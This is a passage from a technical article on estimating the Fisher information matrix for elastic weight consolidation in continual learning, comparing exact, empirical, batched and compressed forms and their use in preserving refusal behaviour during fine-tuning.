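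The batched version probably exists because PyTorch, the standard software for training networks, by default returns one gradient for a whole batch rather than one per example. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square that batch gradient, so van de Ven thinks the batched version is probably the most used in the field. Its result differs from the average of the squared per-example gradients because the square of a sum contains cross terms. If two examples have scores of +1 and −1 for some weight, the empirical estimate is 1, but a batch containing both gives 0.

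When labels are drawn from the model, the cross terms average to zero, and the batched form divided by the batch size is an unbiased estimate. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) explain this result in *Fishers for Free?* and add that it does not hold when the labels come from the dataset. In an extreme case, at an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so a single batch containing the whole training set would give every weight an importance of zero.

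A paper's wording does not always make clear which version it used, either. Kunstner and colleagues note that statisticians often write "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with sampled inputs and the model's own outputs, which most machine-learning papers call the Fisher. Accounts of EWC also differ. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) describes the version with dataset labels as standard practice and cites Kirkpatrick and colleagues for it. Kunstner and colleagues instead list EWC among the methods that other programmers re-implemented with that version. According to van de Ven, the original EWC paper does not specify how to compute the matrix.

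### The warning against the empirical version

The problem with the empirical Fisher is easiest to see in regression. For a prediction f(x) with Gaussian noise of variance one, the true Fisher is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ. The empirical Fisher is the average of r² ∇f ∇fᵀ, where r = f(x) − y is the error on an example. An example with an error of 0.1 therefore counts a hundredth as much as one with an error of 1, however strongly its prediction depends on the weights.

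If the network fits every example exactly, all the errors are zero and so is the empirical Fisher. Every direction in weight space is then null, including those along which the predictions change fastest. The true Fisher is still nonzero along those directions. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so Kunstner and colleagues expect the empirical Fisher to be close to zero at the end of training, when developers usually compute it.

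They also show that an accurate model does not guarantee that the two matrices match. In their logistic regression examples, the matrices match at the minimum when both classes have the same spread, as the model implicitly assumes. When the spreads differ, the empirical version can be arbitrarily wrong even with unlimited data. The models whose matrices differed classified at least 85 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the model whose matrices matched.

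Those experiments, however, tested optimizers. An optimizer multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the estimated Fisher matrix, so an underestimate makes the steps too long. A penalty uses the matrix itself, so an underestimate leaves the old behaviour unprotected. The algebra also applies to penalties, but the poor training runs do not show how well a penalty would work.

Wiest derives the empirical version by requiring the loss on each old example to stay constant to first order. This derivation does not depend on the empirical Fisher resembling the true Fisher. But the loss on a well-fitted example barely changes at first, even if it changes a lot as the parameters move further.

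### A confident prediction

Take the yes-or-no model again, now as a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 1 − ε. Let z be its logit, the log of the odds in favour of the correct class. The exact Fisher is still the product of the two probabilities, but it helps to see what each class contributes. The score is ε for the correct class and −(1 − ε) for the wrong one, so the average square is

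(1 − ε) × ε² + ε × (1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε)

The dataset contains only the correct label, so the empirical Fisher is ε². At ε = 0.001, the exact Fisher is 0.000999 and the empirical Fisher is 0.000001. Both are small because the model is confident, but the exact Fisher is 999 times as large. Nearly all of it comes from the wrong class, which has a probability of 0.001 but a squared score about a million times that of the correct class.

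That makes sampling unreliable. A developer who draws 100 labels for this example has a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never drawing the wrong class, and the sampled estimate then equals the empirical one. If the wrong class turns up once, the estimate is about 0.01, ten times too high. The sampled Fisher is right on average, but no set of 100 draws for this example gives a value close to the right one. Averaging over many inputs helps, because a weight that matters for thousands of examples is estimated from thousands of draws.

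For a weight θ that acts through z, each of these values is multiplied by (∂z/∂θ)². The estimates for a single example therefore differ only by a constant factor, which the penalty strength λ could absorb. With several examples, this factor can differ from one example to another, so a single λ cannot absorb it. Suppose weights A and B affect z equally strongly, but A affects only an example with ε = 0.1 and B only an example with ε = 0.001. The exact Fisher makes A 90 times as important as B, whereas the empirical Fisher makes it 10,000 times as important, so under the empirical Fisher a λ large enough to hold B in place would freeze A.

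B's low score is correct for small changes: when a model is 99.9 per cent sure, a small change in the logit hardly changes its output. The score is misleading for large changes. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the logit from about 6.9 to zero, so that the model gives both classes equal probability. The actual KL divergence from the old output is 0.685, whereas the quadratic formula predicts 0.024 with the exact Fisher and 0.000024 with the empirical one. Using the exact Fisher raises the prediction a thousandfold, but it is still almost thirty times too small, because the output becomes sensitive to the logit only after the weights have moved.

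Language models behave similarly. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, prove that the exact contribution of one token position to Fᵢᵢ is the variance, over tokens drawn from the model, of the rate at which each token's logit changes with weight i. This variance is small if one token has nearly all the probability, or if the logits of the likely tokens all change at similar rates. For two classes, the formula reduces to ε(1 − ε).

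In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, the average contribution per token to the true Fisher, over all weights, fell from 22.2 to 10.7 millionths during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The same average computed as if all tokens were equally likely rose from 141 to 243 millionths. So the logits as a whole became more sensitive to the weights while the true Fisher halved. Each checkpoint wrote its own answers, so some of the change may come from differences in the text. The drop in the true Fisher is one reason to expect a safety Fisher to shrink once a model refuses confidently.

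Zhang and colleagues also prove that, on the same prompts, the expected training gradient for weight i is at most √Fᵢᵢ times a factor that depends on the training signal. Weights with a low true Fisher therefore tend to receive small gradients, and may stay where they are without any penalty. In supervised fine-tuning, however, the factor measures how far the new answers differ from the model's own. It can be very large, so these weights can still receive large gradients when the new data contradict the old behaviour. In the two-class example, training on the more probable label under the model gives a gradient of 0.001 in the logit, and training on the other label gives 0.999, although the Fisher is 0.000999 in both cases.

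### How much the choice matters in practice

Van de Ven ran EWC with each estimate on two standard sequences of image tasks. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, and Split CIFAR-10 divides the ten CIFAR-10 classes in the same way. The network had a separate output layer for each task. The accuracies are averages over 30 runs at the best λ for each estimate, and the times are for all of training on Split CIFAR-10.

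| Estimate | Split MNIST, % | Split CIFAR-10, % | Time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 inputs per task | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Batched, 128 per batch | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

All of the Fisher estimates capture most of the penalty's benefit. On Split CIFAR-10 the penalty adds at least 13.7 points, and replacing the empirical Fisher with the exact one adds another 1.6. Van de Ven regards the advantage of the exact version as substantial, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming. The standard errors are 0.65 points for the exact version and 0.77 for the empirical one, so if the runs were independent, the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error.

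The result for 500 inputs is the most useful in the table because it nearly matches the full exact version and took about a fifth of the extra time that sampling needed. Using every label on a few inputs may therefore be better than using one label each on many inputs. This fits the two-class example, where the sampled estimate depends on whether a rare label happens to be drawn. Using every label is hard for a language model because it requires tens of thousands of gradients per position. Drawing several tokens at each position is possible, but it can still miss the alternatives if they are rare enough.

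The estimates also needed very different values of λ. On Split MNIST, the best λ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact version. This is partly because averaging the loss over a batch of 128 before squaring the gradient gives a result 128 times smaller than the average squared gradient, if the individual gradients are independent with mean zero. A developer who copies λ from a paper that used another estimate may end up with almost no penalty, or with one so strong that the network can barely learn. Van de Ven therefore advises against copying λ, and suspects that many published results for EWC are worse than they need be.

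Other comparisons have found little difference between the sampled and empirical versions. Wiest rescaled the two diagonals to the same mean and tested them on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. The sampled version scored 0.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.2 to 1.4.

The closest agreement between the true and the empirical Fisher comes from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a language model with 67 million weights learns grammar. It uses influence functions, which need a curvature matrix to estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a prediction. Rankings of 500,000 sentences with the two matrices had a correlation of 0.998, and their top 60,000 sentences overlapped by 97 per cent. The conditions favoured agreement, because a small model is seldom certain of the next word on Wikipedia,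 so the real words look much like its own samples. The study's usual settings also add a tenth of the mean eigenvalue to each layer's matrix, which would hide differences among small entries. And the study compared rankings of sentences, whereas a penalty depends on the scores of weights. Results could be quite different for a set of refusals that the model is nearly certain of.

### Repairs for well-fitted examples

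Two papers from 2026 try to restore the importance of examples the model already handles well. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) starts from the last layer of a classifier. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. When the model is confident and correct, this gradient is close to zero for every class, so the last layer gets almost no protection, and the small gradients pass back to the earlier layers too.

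The proposed remedy is to reverse the sign of every logit when computing the importance scores, while still training with the ordinary logits. A model that was nearly certain of the right answer then assigns it a probability near zero, so the gradient is large. In the two-class example, the importance becomes (1 − ε)², which is 0.998 at ε = 0.001. This is exactly the empirical Fisher for the same two-class dataset with every label swapped.

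Reversing the logits greatly improved EWC's accuracy in some tests. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Liu and Chang trained a network on 50 classes and then on the other 50 in ten groups of five. Final accuracy over all classes was 5.76 per cent with plain EWC and 58.94 per cent with reversed logits. When they divided the classes equally among ten tasks, reversing the logits raised final accuracy from 10.60 to 35.02 per cent. They also trained a vision-language model on four question-answering and reasoning tasks in turn. Reversing the logits raised its final accuracy on the first task from 18.7 to 33.6 per cent and changed accuracy on the last task by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

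Some of this gap may come from a weak baseline. Liu and Chang built their classification experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries whose EWC squares batch gradients. If they kept that code for plain EWC, the comparison mixes the effect of reversing the logits with the effects of batching and of λ. Wiest also tested logit reversal. With a pretrained image model on ImageNet-R, it scored 56.9 per cent, against 59.8 per cent for plain EWC. On an image-segmentation task it did much better than plain EWC, scoring 0.31 against 0.09. In both comparisons, Wiest chose the settings using the same scores the paper reports, so the results are less reliable than a test on held-out data.

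When there are many classes, reversal also makes many unlikely outputs contribute to the gradient along with the correct one, because the reversed probabilities are highest for those the model assigns the lowest probability. In a language model, these would be thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, and it is unclear why a penalty should protect their logits.

Wiest's own repair keeps the ordinary logits and changes how much each example counts. Let r be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's outputs, and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The gradient with respect to the weights is then g = Jᵀr. The empirical Fisher averages ggᵀ, which grows with the square of r. Improved EWC divides that factor out:

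M = (1/N) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ / (‖rₙ‖² + τ)

There is a geometric reason for this division. The outputs that give an old example the same loss form a surface, and r is perpendicular to it. With τ = 0, each term measures, to first order, the squared distance that the output moves off this surface, whereas EWC measures the squared change in the loss. The output can move far off the surface with little change in the loss if the loss is nearly flat there, as it is for a confident prediction. Wiest notes that Wu and colleagues proposed the same matrix for optimization in 2024. For regression with a single output, this matrix equals the true Fisher.

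The constant τ, which Wiest calls damping, prevents division by zero. In the main test it was one hundredth of the median ‖r‖². If the median example in the two-class model has ε = 0.01, an example with ε = 0.001 keeps half its weight, and one with ε = 0.0001 keeps a hundredth. The repair therefore changes the error at which examples lose most of their weight, but an example that the model fits perfectly still contributes nothing.

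For the single logit, the methods assign these importance values:

| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Fisher | 0.09 | 0.000999 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Reversed logits | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| Normalised gradients, τ = 0 | 1 | 1 |

For classifiers, both repairs give confident examples far more weight than the true Fisher does, so neither is a better estimate of the Fisher matrix, and the resulting penalty no longer approximates the KL divergence. They protect the logits so that the model keeps its margin of safety as well as its present answers. This is wasteful for small updates, but it may be closer to what a developer wants for larger ones, because the quadratic formula badly underestimates the harm of losing the whole margin.

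In the held-out test on ImageNet-R, Wiest used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, to fine-tune a pretrained image model on ten tasks of 20 classes, in ten different orders. Final accuracy was 28.1 per cent without a penalty, 64.2 per cent with the empirical Fisher and 66.2 per cent with normalised gradients. The gain of 2.00 points over the empirical Fisher has a 95 per cent interval from 0.93 to 3.07. For both methods, the largest λ tried performed best in validation, so a stronger penalty might have changed the gap.

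The repair gave no gain on TRACE, a sequence of language tasks, with a three-billion-weight model. The difference was −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 1.3. This is weak evidence about which estimate is better, because EWC itself had almost no effect there. The average score was 57.0 per cent both with the empirical penalty and without any penalty, while training on all the tasks together reached 63.9 per cent.

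The clearest evidence for normalising concerns wrong labels. A confident model makes a large error on a mislabelled example, so that example dominates the empirical Fisher. Wiest trained a network with 32 hidden units on 512 points after flipping 5 per cent of the labels. The flipped examples supplied 78 per cent of the empirical Fisher's trace but only 5 per cent of the normalised matrix's. They also turned the empirical Fisher's leading direction well away from that of the clean examples, but hardly moved the normalised matrix's.

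The same weakness appeared in larger networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Flipping 25 per cent of the labels reduced final accuracy from 56 to 28 per cent with plain EWC, but only from 60 to 53 per cent with normalised gradients and from 59 to 46 per cent with reversed logits. The true Fisher never uses the dataset's labels, so flipped labels can affect it only through the trained weights.

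### Reusing the optimizer's statistics

Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight:

v ← αv + (1 − α)(average gradient of the batch)²

Li and colleagues asked whether this average could replace the Fisher diagonal without extra computation. Unlike the empirical Fisher, this average squares the gradient after averaging over the batch, as the batched estimate does, and includes gradients computed at earlier weights. With the usual α of 0.999, a gradient from 1,000 steps ago has 37 per cent as much influence as the latest one.

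For EWC on CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks, accuracy was 75.3 per cent with the optimizer's average and 76.0 per cent with the empirical Fisher. The optimizer's average had to be rescaled by the number of examples. Without rescaling, accuracy was 61.5 per cent, slightly below the 61.8 per cent for no penalty. Computing the Fisher diagonals for the task sequence took about 21 minutes, while loading and rescaling the optimizer's average took less than a second.

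On a harder version of the scrambled-digits test, in which the network must also identify which task an image belongs to, replacing the empirical Fisher with the optimizer's average lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 29.6 per cent. Accuracy without a penalty was 46.7 per cent.

The scale of an importance estimate does not matter when a method only uses it to rank the weights. Li and colleagues removed 75 per cent of the weights of an image classifier, starting with the least important. The classifier's accuracy was then 64.8 per cent with the Fisher ranking, 63.9 with the optimizer's ranking and 58.8 with a random choice. When they used the rankings to choose which weights of a fine-tuned language model should keep their new values, the average scores were 82.4, 82.3 and 73.2, in the same order. A crude estimate can evidently rank weights well enough for these purposes.

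The main limitation for safety work is that the optimizer's average reflects the data used late in training, so it can serve as a safety Fisher only if the last stage consisted of safety examples. Developers also seldom release optimizer statistics with a model's weights.

### Tokens or whole answers

The log-probability of a language model's answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The answer's score for a given weight is therefore h = ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_T, where ξₜ is the derivative of token t's log-probability with respect to that weight. One can square the total to get h², or square each token's score and add the squares to get Σₜ ξₜ².

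If the model wrote the answer, squaring the total score and summing the squared token scores give the same result on average. Zhang and colleagues prove this from the fact that the next token's score has mean zero given the text so far, so the product of an earlier score and a later one also has mean zero and only the squares remain. These products are not zero in any particular answer, so squaring the total usually adds noise. It also gives one gradient per answer instead of one per token, which makes the maximum rank of the estimate much lower.

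If the answer comes from a dataset, summing the squares of the token scores and squaring their total measure different things. Suppose a refusal has ten tokens and each has a score of 0.001 for some weight. The squares add up to 0.00001, but the square of the total is 0.0001, ten times as much. If half the scores were negative, the square of the total would be zero. If the penalty is meant to keep each old loss constant, squaring the total protects the probability of the whole refusal and lets the token probabilities change as long as the changes cancel, whereas squaring each score protects the probability of every token.

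An answer's weight in the Fisher estimate also depends on how the code handles length. Suppose the model wrote the answers and every token contributes equally on average. If the code sums the token scores, a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as a 10-token answer. If it averages the loss over the tokens before squaring the whole gradient, the short answer counts ten times as much as the long one. Changing one line of code can therefore shift the relative influence of a short refusal and a long helpful answer by a factor of a hundred.

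A noisy estimate from whole answers can still find the most important weights. Zhang and colleagues used 800 prompts with one sampled answer each. Before training, the top 1 per cent of weights by this estimate contained 47 per cent of the top 1 per cent by gradient size, compared with 1 per cent for a random choice. Training only the top 0.1 per cent then achieved 85 per cent of the improvement from training all the weights. These results concern the top of the ranking, so they do not show that 800 answers are enough to distinguish a weight that never matters from one that matters only for rare outputs.

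Sampling whole answers also changes what the estimate covers. If a model complies with some harmful requests, its sampled answers include that compliance, and the penalty will help preserve it. A developer can avoid most of this by using the dataset's refusal as the preceding text and sampling only the next token from the model at each position. Wiest's sampled version works this way on TRACE. It measures how the model's next-token probabilities would change along a refusal, including refusals the model would not have written itself.

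## Diagonal and other compressed forms of the Fisher matrix

A large model's full Fisher matrix is too big to store. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) estimate that it takes up several terabytes for a network with millions of weights. For seven billion weights, it would take up about 200 million terabytes in 32-bit numbers, while the diagonal would take up 28 gigabytes, the same as the weights. As Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, EWC also needs a frozen copy of the old weights, which brings the total to three times the size of the model.

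Storing the gradients that go into the matrix avoids having to build it. With N gradients g₁ to g_N, the full empirical penalty for a weight change δ is (λ/2N) Σₙ (gₙᵀδ)², which requires only those N vectors. But each vector has one entry per model parameter, so storing the gradients for 1,000 refusals would still take 28 terabytes.

### What the diagonal discards

The off-diagonal entry Fᵢⱼ is the average product of the scores of weights i and j. It is positive if raising either weight tends to move the outputs the same way, and negative if their effects tend to cancel. A penalty without these entries is the sum of the penalties for moving each weight alone.

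In the model y = abx at (1, 1), both diagonal entries are 1 and so is the entry between them. With λ = 1, two steps of equal length cost:

| Step in (a, b) | Actual rise in loss | Full penalty | Diagonal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02205 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.01 |

The diagonal penalty is less than half the actual damage for the first step and 200 times the actual damage for the second. Each weight has a positive score because moving it alone changes the product, but moving both weights in opposite directions barely changes it. Positive scores for every weight are therefore not evidence that the Fisher matrix is invertible.

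The underestimate grows with the number of weights that act together. If n weights all have the same effect on the output and all move by t, the full penalty is ½n²t² and the diagonal penalty is ½nt². This is the worst case, since the full penalty never exceeds n times the diagonal one. The same factor appears in a bound on forgetting in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun et al., 2026). When the penalty dominates the new task's curvature, the bound for EWC is proportional to the number of weights divided by the smallest diagonal entry, so it is infinite if any diagonal entry is zero.

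If a weight's diagonal entry is zero, its score is zero for every example, so its whole row of the Fisher matrix is zero and the full penalty doesn't depend on that weight either. Keeping only the diagonal never adds a null direction, but it removes every null direction that involves a weight with a positive diagonal entry.

This can make the diagonal penalty safer far from the old parameters. For the new task with loss ½(a − 2)², the full penalty led to (2, 0) and destroyed the old function at every λ. With the diagonal penalty and λ = 1, the minimum is at (1.5, 1), where the old and new losses are both 0.125. Raising λ to 10 lowers the old loss to 0.004 but raises the new loss to 0.41. The diagonal penalty still misses (2, ½), which solves both tasks perfectly, because it adds a penalty of 0.625 there at λ = 1.

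If the new target is instead a = 1.1, the full penalty leaves a loss of 0.00005 on the old task and zero on the new one, while the diagonal penalty at λ = 1 leaves 0.00125 on each. So the diagonal is a worse approximation near the reference weights but, in this model, a better safeguard far from them. That may be part of the reason EWC works so well. The diagonal penalty doesn't help at (0, 0), where the diagonal entries are also zero.

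### Dependence on coordinates

The diagonal penalty does not depend on the units of individual weights. Suppose a program stores a′ = 10a instead of a. The score for a′ is a tenth of the score for a, so the Fisher entry for a′ is a hundredth as large. The square of any step is a hundred times as large, so the penalty stays the same.

The diagonal penalty does depend on the directions of the axes. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the coordinates u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. At a = b = 1, the Fisher matrix in these coordinates is diagonal, with entries 2 and 0. The diagonal penalty now equals the full one, so it is 0.02 for the first step in the table and zero for the second, even though the model and the steps are the same.

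The full matrix does not have this problem for infinitesimal steps. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old, a small step δ becomes Jδ and the Fisher matrix F becomes J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹. The J's cancel in the quadratic form, which is how Garg and colleagues prove that the Fisher norm of such a step is the same in all smooth coordinates. A penalty, however, measures finite steps. In the coordinates log a and log b, the full penalty for moving from (1, 1) to (2, ½) is zero, which is correct, but in a and b it is 0.125. The full penalty is therefore independent of coordinates only when the change between them is linear.

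Methods that rank or freeze weights by their raw scores are even less robust, because they don't multiply the score by a step. The scores for a and b are 1 and 1 at (1, 1), ¼ and 4 at (2, ½), and 4 and ¼ at (½, 2). All three settings compute the same function, but freezing the higher-scoring weight would freeze b in the second and a in the third. In a ReLU network, halving a unit's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones multiplies the incoming scores by four and divides the outgoing scores by four.

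Multiplying each score by the square of the weight removes this effect. The product, Fᵢᵢθᵢ², is 1 for both weights at all three settings, although rotating the axes still changes it. Half of this product is the estimated increase in loss from setting that weight to zero.

### Kronecker-factored blocks

Ritter and colleagues keep the interactions within each layer of the network and drop those between layers. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give h = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to h. The score of the weight in row j and column k is gⱼxₖ, so the Fisher entry for two weights in the layer is an average of the form

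E[gⱼ gₗ xₖ xₘ]

Storing all of these would still be impossible. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and its block would have about 280 trillion entries. The Kronecker approximation treats the inputs and the gradients as independent and replaces the average by a product:

E[gⱼ gₗ] × E[xₖ xₘ]

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the Kronecker-factored approximation stores two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, G for the gradients and Q for the inputs. Together they hold 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the diagonal. For a layer four times as wide on one side as on the other, they hold just over four times as many as the diagonal. The penalty for a weight change ΔW is λ/2 times the sum of the elementwise products of ΔW and GΔWQ, so it can be computed without forming the layer's full Fisher block.

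The Kronecker penalty Q preserves null directions that come from a layer's inputs. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the two inputs are always equal. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves y unchanged, and Q is zero along that direction, whereas the diagonal penalty is positive. In y = abx, however, the weights a and b belong to different layers, so each block is a single number. Q then equals the diagonal penalty, and the null direction is lost. Q also loses the null directions from rescaling a ReLU unit, because each involves two layers.

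The approximation can also have a much higher rank than the data supports. With N gradients, G and Q can each have rank N, so their Kronecker product can have rank N². With 1,000 gradients, the block should constrain at most 1,000 directions, but the approximation may constrain a million because it assumes independence.

Ritter and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 scrambled-digit tasks, one after another. With the Kronecker form, average accuracy after the last task was above 90 per cent, almost as high as for a network trained on all the data at once. At each of the three penalty strengths they compare in detail, the Kronecker form was more accurate than the diagonal on the first task, on the latest task and on average. Recomputing the curvature of every old task at the current weights made no significant difference, so on these tasks ignoring interactions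 between weights did more harm than using old curvature estimates.

Chen and Garner (2024), in *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared the two forms on OPT, a family of open language models. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on several datasets, including MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then measured the models' perplexity on text like that used in pretraining. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

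| Model and new data | Before | No penalty | Equal penalty | Diagonal | Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights, MNLI | 15.40 | 523.7 | 33.65 | 18.67 | 17.24 |
| 350 million weights, WikiText-103 | 15.40 | 31.74 | 20.61 | 16.87 | 16.08 |
| 1.3 billion weights, MNLI | 11.18 | 23.55 | 15.66 | 11.72 | 11.45 |
| 1.3 billion weights, WikiText-103 | 11.18 | 24.32 | 15.93 | 13.45 | 11.55 |

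The diagonal penalty prevents most of the damage, and the Kronecker form removes between 44 and 84 per cent of what remains. On the new data, the smaller model did slightly better with the Kronecker form than with the diagonal, and the larger model did about equally well with both. Part of the gap may depend on λ, which Chen and Garner varied only by factors of ten. On MNLI with the smaller model, a diagonal penalty ten times as strong reached 16.88, below every Kronecker result they list, but accuracy on the new task fell from 83.7 to 82.0 per cent.

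These runs used 20,000 text samples to estimate the matrix. With only 20 samples, the smaller model's perplexity on MNLI was 21.39 with the Kronecker form and 18.63 with the diagonal, which was almost the same as the diagonal's result with 20,000. The Kronecker form was already better with 200 samples. A developer with very few reference examples may therefore do better with the diagonal.

Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, also found that the Kronecker penalty was the best of the weight penalties they tested on feedforward networks. In recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, it failed badly until they raised λ from 1 to between 100 and 1,000. They explain that a penalty favors good final weights but does not control the path training takes to reach them, so the network may forget the old task on the way. Their own method multiplies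 the new task's gradient by the inverse of the accumulated curvature, the same matrix the penalty uses, at each training step. It did better than the penalty in most tests. The inverse exists only because they start from a prior that adds a constant to the curvature, and it makes the training steps longest in directions that are flat for the old tasks. The method therefore depends even more than a penalty does on those directions being harmless.

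### Rotating before taking the diagonal

Since the diagonal penalty is exact in the right coordinates, one can try to find those coordinates first, as Liu, Masana and colleagues do in *Rotate your Networks* (2018). According to Vitalab's short summary, *rotate your network* (2018), they derive two matrices U₁ and U₂ from a layer's inputs and gradients, and train W′ = U₂ᵀWU₁ᵀ in place of W. EWC then uses the diagonal Fisher for W′. The axes are close to those implied by the Kronecker form, but the importance score along each axis is measured directly instead of computed as a product of two averages.

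For a square layer, storing the two rotation matrices and the diagonal takes about three times as much space as the diagonal alone. Vitalab reports that the rotation gives better results than standard EWC on multiple datasets. Like the Kronecker form, the rotation works within one layer at a time, so it cannot mix a with b.

### Random projection

Li, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Learning with Sketched Structural Regularization*, reduce the number of gradients in the stored-gradient form of the penalty. They randomly assign the N gradients to t groups, flip the sign of each gradient with probability one half, and sum each group. The penalty becomes (λ/2N) Σₖ (wₖᵀδ)², where w₁ to w_t are the sums. Squaring a sum creates cross terms between different gradients, but the random signs make these average to zero.

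Storing t sums takes t times as much memory as storing the diagonal. Li, Krishnan and colleagues found that 50 or fewer sums were enough to outperform the diagonal on scrambled digits and CIFAR-100. For a model with seven billion weights, 50 sums would take 1.4 terabytes.

They also measured each form's approximation error on a small network that classifies points in a plane. The error is the sum of the squared differences between entries, as a share of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. It was 94.7 per cent for the diagonal, 82.8 per cent for exact blocks along the diagonal and 8.1 per cent for 50 random sums. So in that network, most of the matrix lay outside the blocks that layer-by-layer methods try to approximate.

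An error close to 100 per cent is normal for the diagonal when many weights act together. For n weights with identical effects, the diagonal misses a share of 1 − 1/n, which is 99.9 per cent for 1,000 weights. Small eigenvalues also barely affect this error measure. The theoretical guarantee for random sums has the same limitation. Its error term is proportional to the largest eigenvalue, so a direction with a small eigenvalue may lose its whole penalty. With 50 sums, the compressed matrix has rank at most 50, so the remaining directions have no penalty.

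### A single direction for diffusion models

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, keep only one direction of the Fisher matrix. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. They found that, for very noisy inputs, the gradients g from different examples nearly all lie along their mean μ. The empirical Fisher is then close to cμμᵀ, where c is the average of (μᵀg)² divided by ‖μ‖⁴. The penalty is (λ/2) c (μᵀδ)², which requires storing one number per weight, as the diagonal does.

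The measurements support this better than the proof does. In a small model of handwritten digits, the second eigenvalue was as low as 2.2 per cent of the first. The proof assumes a linear network and replaces the matrix xxᵀ for a noisy image x with a multiple of the identity, which is wrong for any single image with more than one pixel. The result is also specific to diffusion models. In a variational autoencoder, another type of image generator, the top eigenvalue made up only about half of the total, compared with roughly 99 per cent for the diffusion model at its noisiest steps. The Fisher spectrum of Pythia-1B had no dominant group of directions.

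In the main tests, Wang and colleagues trained image generators on one group of classes after another. They combined each penalty with distillation, which trains the new model to match the old one on images the old one generated. The scores below are average Fréchet inception distances, which compare generated images with real ones; lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
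| Distillation only | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Distillation and diagonal | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Distillation and one direction | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Diagonal only | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| One direction only | 120.0 | 74.3 |

With distillation, the single direction scores 22 points higher than the diagonal on CIFAR-10 and 25 points higher on ImageNet. Without distillation the advantage is smaller, and on handwritten digits the diagonal is slightly better. One would expect this, because the penalty constrains only one direction and distillation has to constrain the others. Wang and colleagues used the same λ of 15,000 for every task, so some of the gap may come from a λ that suits the diagonal poorly. Approximations with two to five directions, found by an iterative search, did no better than the mean gradient.

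### Projection with stored gradients

The method of Garg and colleagues uses the diagonal Fisher and also stores 80 full gradients from each old task. It removes the part of each update that overlaps with these gradients, as defined by the Fisher matrix, instead of adding a penalty. In the abx model, a stored gradient of (1, 1) retains the interaction between a and b that the diagonal loses.

The published formula removes the overlap completely only if the new task's Fisher matrix is the identity. Let G hold the old gradients as columns, and let v be the update before the final rescaling. Substituting the formula into GᵀF_old v gives GᵀF_old(F_new⁻¹g − g), which is generally not zero. The experiments also use diagonal Fisher matrices, so the coordinate independence that Garg and colleagues prove for the full matrix does not apply to them.

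The projection was more accurate than EWC on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, about equal on rotated digits and poor on scrambled digits. It took 40 to 80 per cent longer to train, but its results varied less with the settings.

For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the storage costs compare as follows, leaving out the copy of the reference weights.

| Form | Numbers stored, millions | Interactions kept |
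|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 17 | None |
| Kronecker factors | 34 | Within the layer, approximately |
| Rotation and diagonal | 50 | Within the layer, approximately |
| 50 random sums | 839 | Across layers, in at most 50 directions |
| Mean gradient | 17 | Across layers, in one direction |
| Diagonal and 80 gradients | 1,359 | Across layers, in at most 80 directions per task |

The cheap forms that keep many directions thus lose the interactions between layers, and the forms that keep those interactions cover few directions.

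Storing the full Fisher matrix would not solve every problem. De Haan and colleagues consider a classifier that learns new classes while sharing one output layer with the old ones. Each new image pushes down the outputs for the old classes by an amount that depends on the image. A weight penalty, whether it uses the full matrix or only the diagonal, adds the same gradient for every image, so it can cancel this effect on average but not image by image.

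### Low-rank adapters

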